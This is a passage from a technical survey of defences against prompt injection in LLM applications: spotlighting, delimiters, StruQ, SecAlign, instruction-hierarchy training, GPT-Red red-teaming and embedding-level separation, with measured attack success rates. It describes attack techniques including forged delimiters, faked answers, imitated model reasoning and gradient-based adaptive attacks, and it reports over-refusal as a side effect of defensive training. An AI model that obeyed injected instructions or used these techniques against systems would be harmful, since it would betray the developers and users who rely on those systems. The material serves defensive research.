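|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| Labels with a colon | All | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | One third | 33% | 0% |
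| ChatML | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | None | 94% | 75% |

Averaged over all seven rows, escaping lowered the success rate from 68 to 54 percent. This average is a poor guide for any one application, because the rate fell by 44 points with Llama 3 markers and not at all with colon labels. Escaping also left the attacker's order in the prompt, and with XML tags GPT-4o mini still obeyed it in three quarters of trials. Each figure comes from only 48 trials, so small differences between rows mean little.

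The choice of model mattered more than escaping. Escaping lowered the success rate of the same attack by only 6 percentage points on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2 on GPT-4.1 mini, and the attack still succeeded in more than 90 percent of trials on both models. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted both attacks almost entirely, with or without escaping. For the attack on the secret, escaping made no statistically significant difference on any model.

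The markers reached these models as ordinary text. Escaping might help more on a server that turns typed markers into control tokens, though safe encoding would be a better fix there. The study recommends keeping the escaped slot, which has no downside, but not relying on it. It also recommends neutralising the markers that the application's own format uses. Other templating engines escape different characters, so developers would need to check theirs separately.

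### Spotlighting

Spotlighting changes untrusted text to mark it, so that the model can more easily distinguish it from the rest of the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez et al., 2024) introduced three forms of the technique. In each, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text.

- **Delimiting** puts a chosen symbol before and after the text.
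- **Datamarking** puts a symbol throughout the text, usually in place of each space. The customer's email might begin `The^kettle^arrived^with^a^cracked^lid`.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into another form, such as base64, which turns it into a string of characters that people can't easily read but a capable model can decode.

The researchers tested these forms on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without any defence, the attack succeeded about 60 percent of the time in one experiment and about 50 percent in another. A written warning made almost no difference, and adding delimiters roughly halved the rate. Datamarking cut the success rate to 3.1 percent and encoding cut it to 0.0 percent. When the same model answered questions about documents, the rates were 8.0 percent with datamarking and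 1.8 percent with encoding.

Hines and colleagues used a lenient definition of a successful defence for these rates. They counted an attack as successful only if it completely displaced the model's task, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword was a failed attack. They report the same trends under a stricter measure.

Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance on four standard language benchmarks, although Hines and colleagues say it may not suit some inputs, such as code. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well on most of them. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding for the most capable models and at least datamarking for others. They advised against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbols can forge them. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

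Hines and colleagues meant the marks to signal continuously where the text came from, but said they didn't clearly understand why spotlighting worked. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that inserting a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body helped mainly by breaking up the tokens in phrases that trigger an attack. If that is why spotlighting works, the marks disrupt known attacks more than they teach the model whom to obey, and an attacker could look for wording that still works. This fits the success of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on spotlighting.

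### Random delimiters

An attacker can copy a fixed delimiter after learning it once. Hines and colleagues suggest generating a new mark for every request and updating the system prompt to match. If the program picks k characters at random from a set of N, an attacker has one chance in N^k of guessing the mark. With five characters picked from 32 punctuation symbols, the chance is about one in 34 million.

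*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) instead draws each delimiter from a pool tested in advance. Of 84 candidates, the most effective were long, with repeated symbols and an explicit label such as "BEGIN". This method adds only 0.06 milliseconds per request, according to *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (2026). But the pool is public, so an attacker can study its delimiters or reuse one that leaks in a reply. The later paper therefore generates a new delimiter for each request.

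Random delimiters leave the untrusted text unchanged, so they should reduce utility less than deleting characters does. An attacker who can't predict the delimiter has to use an unrelated one, which in Chen and colleagues' experiments weakened the attack much more on Llama-7B than on Mistral-7B. Delimiters that nearly matched the real one were almost as effective as exact copies, so a random delimiter with a predictable label could be easier to imitate than the calculation implies. An attack may also need no delimiter, as Willison's faked summary showed.

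### Repeating the task after the data

With prompt sandwiching, the shop's program would ask for a two-sentence summary both before and after the email. The *Model Spec* suggests one reason this could help, since it lets a later message override an earlier one with the same authority. If a model mistakes an order in the email for the user's, the program's repeated request comes after that order and can override it.

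Repeating the request adds little text for a single summary, but an agent that repeats it after every tool result will build up a long prompt. The repeated request should go in a user message, given Anthropic's warning about instructions in tool results. Repetition could also make a model trained against injections less useful. Li and colleagues found that StruQ and SecAlign made models refuse harmless questions that appeared late in a prompt, and such models might also refuse the repeated request.

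Sandwiching also works less well against an injected instruction that adds to the task instead of replacing it. If a hostile email tells the shop's agent to write the summary and then forward an invoice, repeating the request for a summary doesn't contradict the email's instructions. Even when the two requests conflict, an adaptive attacker can usually get past sandwiching.

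## Training models to ignore instructions in data

Marks around untrusted text help only if the model responds to them as the developer intended, and training-based defences try to teach that response. The published methods differ mainly in where the example injections come from and how training treats answers that obey them. The earliest methods built their injections in advance from simple recipes. By 2026, developers were training models against attackers that adapted as the defences improved.

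### StruQ

StruQ, by Chen and colleagues, combines a program that prepares the prompt with a model trained to read its format. Reserved tokens separate the instruction from the data. The program deletes any text in the data that spells one of these tokens, along with double hash marks, which had worked as a substitute. It repeats the deletion until the text stops changing, because removing one marker can join the characters on either side into another. If the marker were AB, a single pass over AABB would leave AB.

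The researchers then fine-tuned the model on an ordinary set of instructions and answers, after altering some of the examples:

| Share of examples | What the data part contains | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The original data | The answer to the real instruction |
| 25% | The original data, then an instruction from another example | The answer to the real instruction |
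| 25% | The original data, [fake delimiter], [wrong answer], [fake delimiter], then an instruction from another example | The answer to the real instruction |

Examples with no data part stay clean, so more than half of all examples are clean. The added instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, so the model can't learn to reject them by subject or style and has to use their position in the prompt. The fake answer in the last row is deliberately different from the correct one, because a model trained with the correct answer there would learn to copy its input.

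Hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on the trained Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. Attacks using exact copies of the delimiters, which had succeeded 96 percent of the time before training, never succeeded afterwards. On Llama-7B without this training, the same attack still succeeded 83 percent of the time with a warning in the prompt and 39 percent with a reminder of the task after the data. StruQ barely affected the quality of ordinary answers.

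Both kinds of altered example made the model more resistant. In a test without the filter, the best of six simple attacks succeeded 41 percent of the time on the undefended model, 16 percent after training on plain injections alone, 3 percent after training on fake delimiters and answers alone, and never after training on both. The researchers also tried to defend against forgery by teaching the model to reject any prompt whose delimiters were wrong, but this raised the best attack's success rate to 70 percent and made the model reject some legitimate prompts.

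StruQ was much weaker against automatically optimised attacks. A gradient-based attack, which uses the model's internals to search for an effective string, still succeeded 58 percent of the time on Llama-7B. Another attack, in which a second language model rewrote each injection to suit the task, succeeded 9 percent of the time on Llama-7B and 36 percent on Mistral-7B. About two thirds of the injections the second model wrote were closely related in meaning to the developer's instruction, whereas StruQ's training examples paired instructions at random.

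### SecAlign

StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely but doesn't directly make the wrong one less likely. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue that this is enough for an image classifier, which chooses among a few labels, but not for a language model. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write V^L different answers of length L. Making one of them more likely has little effect on most of the others, including the one the attacker wants.

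SecAlign therefore trains the model on two answers to the same attacked prompt, one to prefer and one to avoid. The paper gives this example:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | Write a Python function for the task in the data |
| Data, with the injection at the end | Determine whether a number is prime. Do dinosaurs exist? |
| Preferred answer | A Python function that tests for primes |
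| Rejected answer | No, dinosaurs are extinct. |

The question about dinosaurs comes from another example in the dataset, and the rejected answer is the dataset's answer to that question, so nobody has to write attacks or judge responses. About 90 percent of the injections are plain instructions like this one, and the rest include a fake answer with fake delimiters.

The training uses direct preference optimisation, a standard method for teaching models human preferences. It adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

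```
loss = -log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ]
             - β · log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )
```

Here x is the whole prompt, including the injection, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the model made before training. The constant β, which is 0.1 here, controls how far the model may move from that copy. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

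At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training leaves the probability of the Python function unchanged but lowers the dinosaur answer's log probability by 20. The number inside σ becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. The model can also reduce the loss by making the Python function more likely.

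On Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the rejected answers to about -140. SecAlign lowered it to about -300 without making the preferred answers less likely. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the strongest optimised attack succeeded 89 percent of the time without a defence, 27 percent with StruQ and 1 percent with SecAlign. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rates were 97, 45 and 8 percent. Hand-written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign on any of the five models tested.

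These tests counted an attack as successful only if the model's response began with the attacker's chosen word. A response that did the real task first and then obeyed the injection would have counted as a failed attack, so the attack success rates may be too low by the usual definition.

### Meta-SecAlign

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found a more serious problem when they applied SecAlign to the larger Llama-3.3-70B and used the resulting model as an agent. The share of AgentDojo tasks it completed fell from 59.8 to 6.2 percent. In one task, a model received a system message with several instructions, then a user's request to read a landlord's notices and adjust a rent payment. It returned an empty reply because it had been trained with every injection at the end of the data and had learned to ignore the last instruction in the prompt, which here was the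 user's request.

Meta-SecAlign changes the training data in two ways. It puts 45 percent of the injections before the data and 45 percent after it. The other 10 percent, which contain faked answers, stay at the end. It also replaces the dataset's answers with answers from the undefended model, which generates the preferred answer from the prompt without the injection and the rejected answer from the injected task alone. The undefended model doesn't need to resist injections because it is never given both tasks together.

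These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, in percent:

| Measure | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on AgentDojo | 59.8 | 6.2 | 84.5 |
| Utility on WASP, a web navigation test | 62.2 | 45.9 | 59.5 |
| Attack success rate on AgentDojo | 14.7 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Attack success rate on InjecAgent | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Attack success rate on SEP | 99.7 | 12.4 | 4.0 |

SecAlign's perfect score against attacks on AgentDojo is weak evidence of security, because the agent does almost nothing and so has little opportunity to follow injected instructions. Meta-SecAlign's success rates on AgentDojo and InjecAgent also partly reflect prompt sandwiching, which the researchers used for every model in the table.

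The rise in AgentDojo utility to 84.5 percent is unusual. In the logs, the undefended model often failed to call a tool or repeated its calls in a loop. Training removed both faults, though the researchers don't know why. On three other models, from Qwen and Meta, utility fell by one to two points.

The source of the training answers mattered more than their quality. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on GPT-5's answers instead of its own, the attack success rate on SEP rose from 4.0 to 36.2 percent. They attribute the increase to the difference in style between the two models, which training has to overcome before the model can learn anything about injections.

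A team with its own hardware can run this training. It took seven hours on eight H200 processors for the 70-billion-parameter model, and less than half an hour on eight H100s for an 8-billion-parameter one. The training produces a small set of adjustments to the original weights, which anyone running the model can scale up or down to trade some security for utility without retraining. The trained model is still vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and the defence assumes that the application has put the untrusted text in the right role.

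### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

StruQ and SecAlign divide a prompt into instructions and data, but a chat application has more than two sources of text. A developer usually wants the model to follow a user's requests unless they break the application's rules. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow some lower-ranking instructions and ignore others.

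"The Instruction Hierarchy" calls a lower-ranking instruction aligned if it fits the goals and rules of the higher-ranking ones. If the system message sets up an assistant for selling cars, a request to answer in Spanish is aligned. A request to sell a car for a dollar is misaligned, and so is a question about fluid dynamics, which has nothing to do with selling cars.

To create aligned examples, the researchers split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into the poem, the language and the length. They placed these parts in messages of different rank and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For misaligned examples, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

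For tasks such as summarising or translating, "The Instruction Hierarchy" treats every instruction in the text as misaligned. The correct answers came from a model with an extra system message telling it to handle such instructions as data, and GPT-4 was used to discard the cases in which the injection still worked. The model was then trained on these answers without the extra message, so that it would learn to treat the instructions as data without being told to. In one example, the task is to list the main verbs in a text that contains an order to output a greeting, and the correct answer includes "output".

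In the training data, every instruction in web pages and tool results also counted as misaligned, meaning the model should ignore it. A separate model wrote injections into search results and was rewarded whenever one confused the target model. The target was trained to give the answer it would have given without the injection.

Training improved resistance by up to 63 percent on the main tests and by up to 34 percent on kinds of attack left out of the training data, including injections in the results of tools other than web browsing. The model also became worse at two kinds of harmless request, discussed below. According to Chen and colleagues, OpenAI reported using the method in GPT-4o mini.

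### Reinforcement learning on instruction conflicts

The trained hierarchy was fragile. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations in which proprietary models gave a user's request too much weight. Later methods rely more on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

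One version of this training teaches the model to reason about conflicts between instructions before it acts. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user prompts in a training set so that they conflicted with the system prompts. The model being trained earned its reward by following both prompts in the unaltered half and giving priority to the system prompt in the rewritten half, so it had to work out whether the two were compatible.

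OpenAI's version is IH-Challenge, a training set that Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used on GPT-5-Mini. They define the hierarchy with sets of responses. B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that the role in position i would accept, counting down from the system role:

```
B_i = B_(i-1) ∩ C_i    if the two sets have a response in common
B_i = B_(i-1)          otherwise
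```

The model should choose a response from the last set. If the kitchenware shop's system message asks for a two-sentence summary and an email asks for a one-word reply, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the email's demand. But if the email asks for the summary to praise a competitor, a two-sentence summary could do that, and the rule taken literally would allow it. To prevent this, either the system message has to say that emails are material to summarise, or the provider has to deny tool output any authority, as OpenAI's Model Spec does.

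Each training example starts with a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction might require the word "kiwi" in every answer, which the program can check exactly. The tasks are easy on purpose, so that a failure shows a problem with the hierarchy and not a lack of ability. Training then repeats three steps:

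1. An attacker model writes a message for the slot, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, reads the grade and revises the message until its budget runs out.
2. GPT-5-Mini answers the final prompt several times, and the program grades each answer.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the passing answers more likely.

The attacker itself never learns, but its attacks become harder because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

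Average resistance across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on tasks of this kind, with bounties for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained one, despite making more attempts per task against the latter.

The training also changed how useful some prompt defences were. Prompt sandwiching made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant but slightly reduced its capability. On the trained model, additions like this helped little and reduced capability more, and some made the model less resistant. A developer who switches to a newer model should therefore test whether the old prompt defences still help.

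Other researchers have tried to refine the ranking. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and penalises more severe violations more heavily. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) gives individual passages numbered privilege levels, so one message can contain text of different ranks. It marks the levels with tags in the prompt, so an application using them would have to stop strangers from typing the same tags.

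### Attackers inside the training loop

SecAlign's designers considered generating optimised attacks during training but found the available methods far too slow. *SecPO* (2026) makes this practical with a search that needs less computation. For each batch of examples, an attacker model proposes several injections per example, the model in training responds to all of them, and a judge model scores how far each response followed the injection. The method keeps the most successful injection for each example and updates the model with a preferred and a rejected answer, as in SecAlign. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors. The researchers released the resulting injections, so other developers can train on them without running the search.

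OpenAI's method goes further by training the attacker too. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model built for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task, one of several defender models, a goal such as leaking private data, and a place for the attack, usually a single tool result.
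2. The attacker writes an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider couldn't reach.
4. The defender carries on with its task after reading the final attack.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

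When the attacker faced several defenders, it learned to look for each model's particular weakness instead of settling on a narrow set of tricks, as it tended to do with only one.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model in July 2026. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). The company keeps GPT-Red internal because its attacks are effective. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a related system that used reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI could fix them.

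GPT-Red and Ye et al. independently found the same forgery, in which the attacker's text imitates the model's own reasoning. When OpenAI tested it in direct injections, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 percent of the attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 percent. Training can therefore stop most attacks that use a particular forgery, at least in direct injections, once the developer has enough examples of it.

Anthropic also trains Claude to distrust instructions in tool results. Wallace and colleagues cite the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card as an example of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for resisting attacks. According to Chen and colleagues, Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's models both have a defence that gives the tool role low priority. Their tests suggest this protection is uneven. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 almost never called a harmful tool on InjecAgent, but they often answered the harmless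 injected questions in SEP.

### Legitimate instructions and over-refusal

A model that ignores every instruction in its data will also ignore useful ones. Suppose the kitchenware shop keeps its returns procedure in a shared document and wants the email agent to follow it. If the document arrives as a tool result, a model trained with the 2024 version of the hierarchy should ignore the procedure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged this and listed it as something to refine. The developer can copy the procedure into the system message, but this is impractical when an agent has to find its instructions as it works.

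GPT-Red's training makes one exception, for files of standing instructions that users write for a coding agent. It treats these files as privileged and does not let the attacker change them. The agent can then learn to follow them while resisting instructions in other text, but it gets no practice at handling a file that an outsider has edited.

A model trained to ignore instructions in data can still work with them as text. Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase commands without carrying them out. Llama-3.3-70B did this correctly 19.8 percent of the time before Meta-SecAlign training and 78.9 percent afterwards. This kind of training can make a program that summarises or translates more useful as well as more secure. It is less suitable for an agent that has to decide which of a customer's requests to fulfil, and the researchers say their method offers no protection when the agent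 itself must choose which part of the input to follow.

Training a model to ignore instructions in data can also cause over-refusal, in which the model rejects harmless requests because they resemble attacks. In two tests, training on the 2024 instruction hierarchy made GPT-3.5 Turbo worse at answering innocent questions about its system message and at handling harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. The researchers had designed both tests to provoke over-refusal, and expected little effect in ordinary use.

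IH-Challenge includes examples meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests. In one, the system message contains a password and states that it isn't confidential, so refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these examples out of training, the model became slightly more resistant but less useful. Average resistance rose from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, while the score on harmless requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 percent and helpfulness in a separate safety test fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent.

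Even with these examples, training slightly reduced chat quality. GPT-5-Mini gave a better answer than OpenAI's older o1 model in 66 percent of chats, down from 71 percent before the training, and a measure of how much users like its style also fell. Its science and mathematics scores did not fall. OpenAI reports no loss of general capability in GPT-5.6.

### Attacks outside the training set

The main objection to training is that a model may learn to resist only the attacks it has seen. BIPIA, an earlier defence that Chen and colleagues compared with StruQ, is an example. It also fine-tuned a model on injected prompts, but attacks that ordered the model to ignore previous instructions succeeded 54 percent of the time on StruQ's test set, compared with 5 percent on BIPIA's own. The score for the quality of the model's ordinary answers also fell, from 53.9 to 26.0 percent.

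The researchers suspect that BIPIA's training data was the cause, since its injected instructions differed in kind from the real ones. The model could have learned to ignore that kind of instruction wherever it appeared. BIPIA's training set also had no clean examples, and its program did not filter out forged delimiters, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

Those who favour training reply that these early defences used too few attacks, and that a broad and changing set teaches a more general rule. IH-Challenge provides some support for this. Its training tasks are simple text exercises that a short program can grade, yet the trained GPT-5-Mini also did better on attacks against agents. In two static tests, its resistance rose from 44 to 100 percent on OpenAI's internal test of injections in tool results, but only from 88 to 91 percent on CyberSecEval 2, a public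 benchmark.

GPT-Red provides stronger evidence because Wallace and colleagues kept some attacks and tasks out of GPT-5.6's training. They trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests. Grading errors make a perfect score impossible, but the model probably failed against a substantial share of the hardest attacks.

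In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained similar models against three kinds of attacker: a fixed one, a fixed one that could test its attacks on the defender, and one that learned alongside the defender. The model that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most resistant on tests outside its training. This is good evidence that training against an attacker that learns generalises better than training against a fixed one, at least for direct injections, the only kind tested.

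All the evidence from GPT-Red is limited because the same attacker model wrote most of the attacks for both training and testing. It usually controlled a single tool result or a few files, and had less training with images and attacks spread over several turns. The researchers accept that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red did not.

A new attacker can also learn to exploit the weaknesses that remain. After training GPT-5-Mini on IH-Challenge, Guo and colleagues froze it and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against it. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate rose as its training continued. It improved much more slowly when a second model checked each response for violations of the hierarchy.

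## Building the separation into the model's inputs

Even a well-trained model usually learns where a text came from by reading tokens, and an attacker can write text that resembles them. In-model separation gives the model this information outside the text. The application supplies two lists of equal length, one containing the tokens and the other the source of each token:

```
token:   Summarise  this  email  :  The  kettle  arrived  cracked
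source:  0          0     0      0  1    1       1        1
```

Here 0 means instruction and 1 means data. The kitchenware shop's program fills in the second list as it assembles the prompt. A customer can type an exact copy of the closing delimiter, but the program still marks every token of that copy with a 1.

A delimiter marks only the border, so the model has to keep track of which side each later token is on. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) that the delimiter's signal is likely to fade over a long text, such as a novel the model has to summarise. Labelling every token avoids this problem.

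The labels have an effect only if they change the model's calculations. A model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), and its layers then transform these lists step by step. Normally the word "print" has the same embedding whether the developer or a customer wrote it.

### A learned vector for each role

Instructional segment embeddings add a small table to the model, with one vector each for system text, user text, data and the model's own output. The model adds the role's vector to each token's embedding:

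```
input = token embedding + role vector
```

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "print" as (3, 1) and the data vector as (0.2, -0.1). In the customer's email, "print" would enter the model as (3.2, 0.9). Every other word in the email would shift by the same amount. The role vectors have no meaning at first, and fine-tuning adjusts them along with the model's other weights.

Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-13B with attacks that tried to make the model print "hacked". They trained it on clean examples or on examples that included attacks, and placed the test injections either after the data or at both ends of it. These are the average attack success rates, in percent:

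| Training examples | Position of injection | Text labels | Special delimiter tokens | Role vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | After the data | 49.2 | 49.4 | 33.7 |
| Clean | Both ends | 52.9 | 49.3 | 38.9 |
| With attacks | After the data | 7.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| With attacks | Both ends | 19.5 | 17.1 | 9.7 |

Role vectors improved resistance in every comparison, but training on attack examples improved it much more. Without attack examples in training, a faked answer with copied delimiters succeeded about 60 percent of the time against role vectors, compared with 93 percent against special delimiter tokens. Models trained on the same examples scored within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests. On a second benchmark, role vectors raised Llama-3-8B's average resistance by up to 18.7 points. Wu and colleagues tested only single-turn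 conversations and say the method offers limited protection against adaptive attacks.

### Rotating the data by 90 degrees

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, replaced the learned shift with a fixed rotation. Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings, and the model turns the embedding of each data token by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, the rule and its effect on "print" are:

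```
as an instruction:  (x, y)        (3, 1)
as data:            (-y, x)       (-1, 3)
```

Both vectors have length √10, so the rotation changes only the direction. They are at right angles because 3 × (-1) + 1 × 3 = 0. A real embedding has thousands of numbers, and ASIDE applies the same rule to each successive pair, so (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) becomes (-x₂, x₁, -x₄, x₃, …).

In two dimensions, another word might already have the embedding (-1, 3), but real embeddings tend to occupy only part of the available space, so the researchers thought instructions and data could have separate regions. A second, fully learned set of embeddings would also separate them, but it would double the size of the embedding table and require large amounts of labelled training text, whereas the rotation adds no parameters.

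The researchers fine-tuned six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no attack examples. The baseline models had special delimiter tokens and a prompt explaining which part was data. The table gives results in percent on SEP, the test that places harmless extra questions in the data, for four of the models:

| Model | Separation, delimiters | Separation, role vectors | Separation, ASIDE | Utility, delimiters | Utility, ASIDE |
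|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

ASIDE also helped the other two models separate instructions from data, but it lowered their utility on SEP, from 70.3 to 63.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0 to 25.3 percent for Mistral 7B. The researchers consider the Mistral drop an artefact of a brittle test, since that model's AlpacaEval score rose slightly.

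ASIDE also reduced successful attacks, though unevenly. Averaged over the six models, the success rate of indirect injections fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of text tasks and from 45.6 to 28.1 percent on the attacks that add an instruction to print "hacked" after the data. For the "hacked" attacks, it fell from 60.3 to 34.7 percent on Qwen2.5 7B but only from 44.3 to 43.7 percent on Llama 2 7B. The success rate of direct injections fell by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks and hardly changed on two others.

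Role vectors did little better than delimiters in these experiments, which conflicts with Wu and colleagues' results after clean training. The two studies used different models, prompts and training data, so it isn't clear which caused the difference.

### Repeating the signal in every layer

Zverev and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell instructions from data using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. With either role vectors or ASIDE, the classifiers had perfect accuracy at the input. In later layers, accuracy with role vectors dropped to about that of the delimiter model, while accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest.

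A signal added only at the input can therefore weaken on its way through the model. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, addressed this by adding the signal again at every layer. In their method, known as AIR, each layer has its own table of role vectors:

```
new activation = activation + role vector for this layer
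```

Before each layer, the model adds that layer's vector for the token's label to the token's representation. It also adds a vector after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B with three roles, these vectors contain (32 + 1) × 3 × 4,096 numbers, or about 0.4 million, which increases the model's size by 0.005 percent.

Kariyappa and Suh trained three base models on the same attack examples, using delimiters, role vectors at the input, or AIR. Static attacks succeeded at most 1 percent of the time against any of them. They then ran a gradient-based attack, also called white-box because the attacker has the model's weights. It succeeded 77.5 to 99.5 percent of the time on models without a defence. These are the rates, in percent, on the defended models:

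| Model | Training method | Delimiters | Role vectors at input | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuning | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Preference training | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Preference training | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Preference training | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

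AIR had the lowest rate in every row, between 1.4 and 9.3 times lower than the next best method. (The paper's summary gives the lower figure as 1.6, which doesn't match its last result.) AIR usually had little effect on AlpacaEval scores. The largest loss was 4.2 percent, on Llama-3.1-8B after ordinary fine-tuning. On SEP, AIR with preference training had the best separation and utility, but with fine-tuning its utility was sometimes lower than an undefended model's.

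### How much the training contributes

For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate depended on both the architecture and the training. With delimiters and ordinary fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 77 percent of the time. Switching to preference training alone cut this to 13 percent, and replacing delimiters with AIR alone cut it to 11.3 percent. Making both changes cut it to 2.8 percent. The attacker had 200 search steps against the preference-trained models and only 50 against the others, so the comparison probably understates the benefit of preference training.

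An attacker can't change a label, but the model learns what to do with it during training. ASIDE learned this from ordinary instructions and AIR from attacks, and a model could still learn a shortcut from either. *SecPO* states that its training against adaptive attackers is also compatible with these designs.

Token labels may make it easier to train a model without reducing its utility. *Semantic Overlays* (Penman, 2026) compared several defences for Qwen3.5-9B, all trained on the same data. Fine-tuning the model to recognise special tokens around the data raised separation on SEP from 24.3 to 98.1 percent, but lowered utility from 92.5 to 68.4 percent. Adding a learned vector to each data token at each layer, much as AIR does, reached 98.4 percent separation with 92.9 percent utility. This method left the model's own weights frozen, which probably explains much of the difference. On TensorTrust,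 a set of direct attacks written by people, the fine-tuned model did better, following 7.7 percent of the attacks, while the model with added vectors followed 13.1 percent.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that no model can prevent every injection if instructions and data share embeddings without enforced separation. One of its three reasons is that such a model can't reliably recover where a token came from, and correct labels solve this problem. The other two still apply to the designs described so far. Untrusted text still influences the calculations that produce the answer, and no finite training set covers every way of phrasing an instruction.

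### Attacks on newer designs

Designs published in 2026 change more than the embeddings, and their developers have tested them against stronger attacks. Penman's own method, an overlay, uses small trained networks to edit the activations of marked tokens. It cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 12.8 percent to zero with almost no loss of utility. On another benchmark, injections that an attacker model rewrote to get past the defence succeeded 10.8 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent without the overlay. A white-box attack succeeded on 72 percent of 50 test items, which adversarial training reduced to 14 percent. The overlay therefore needed training against strong attacks even though nobody can forge its marks.

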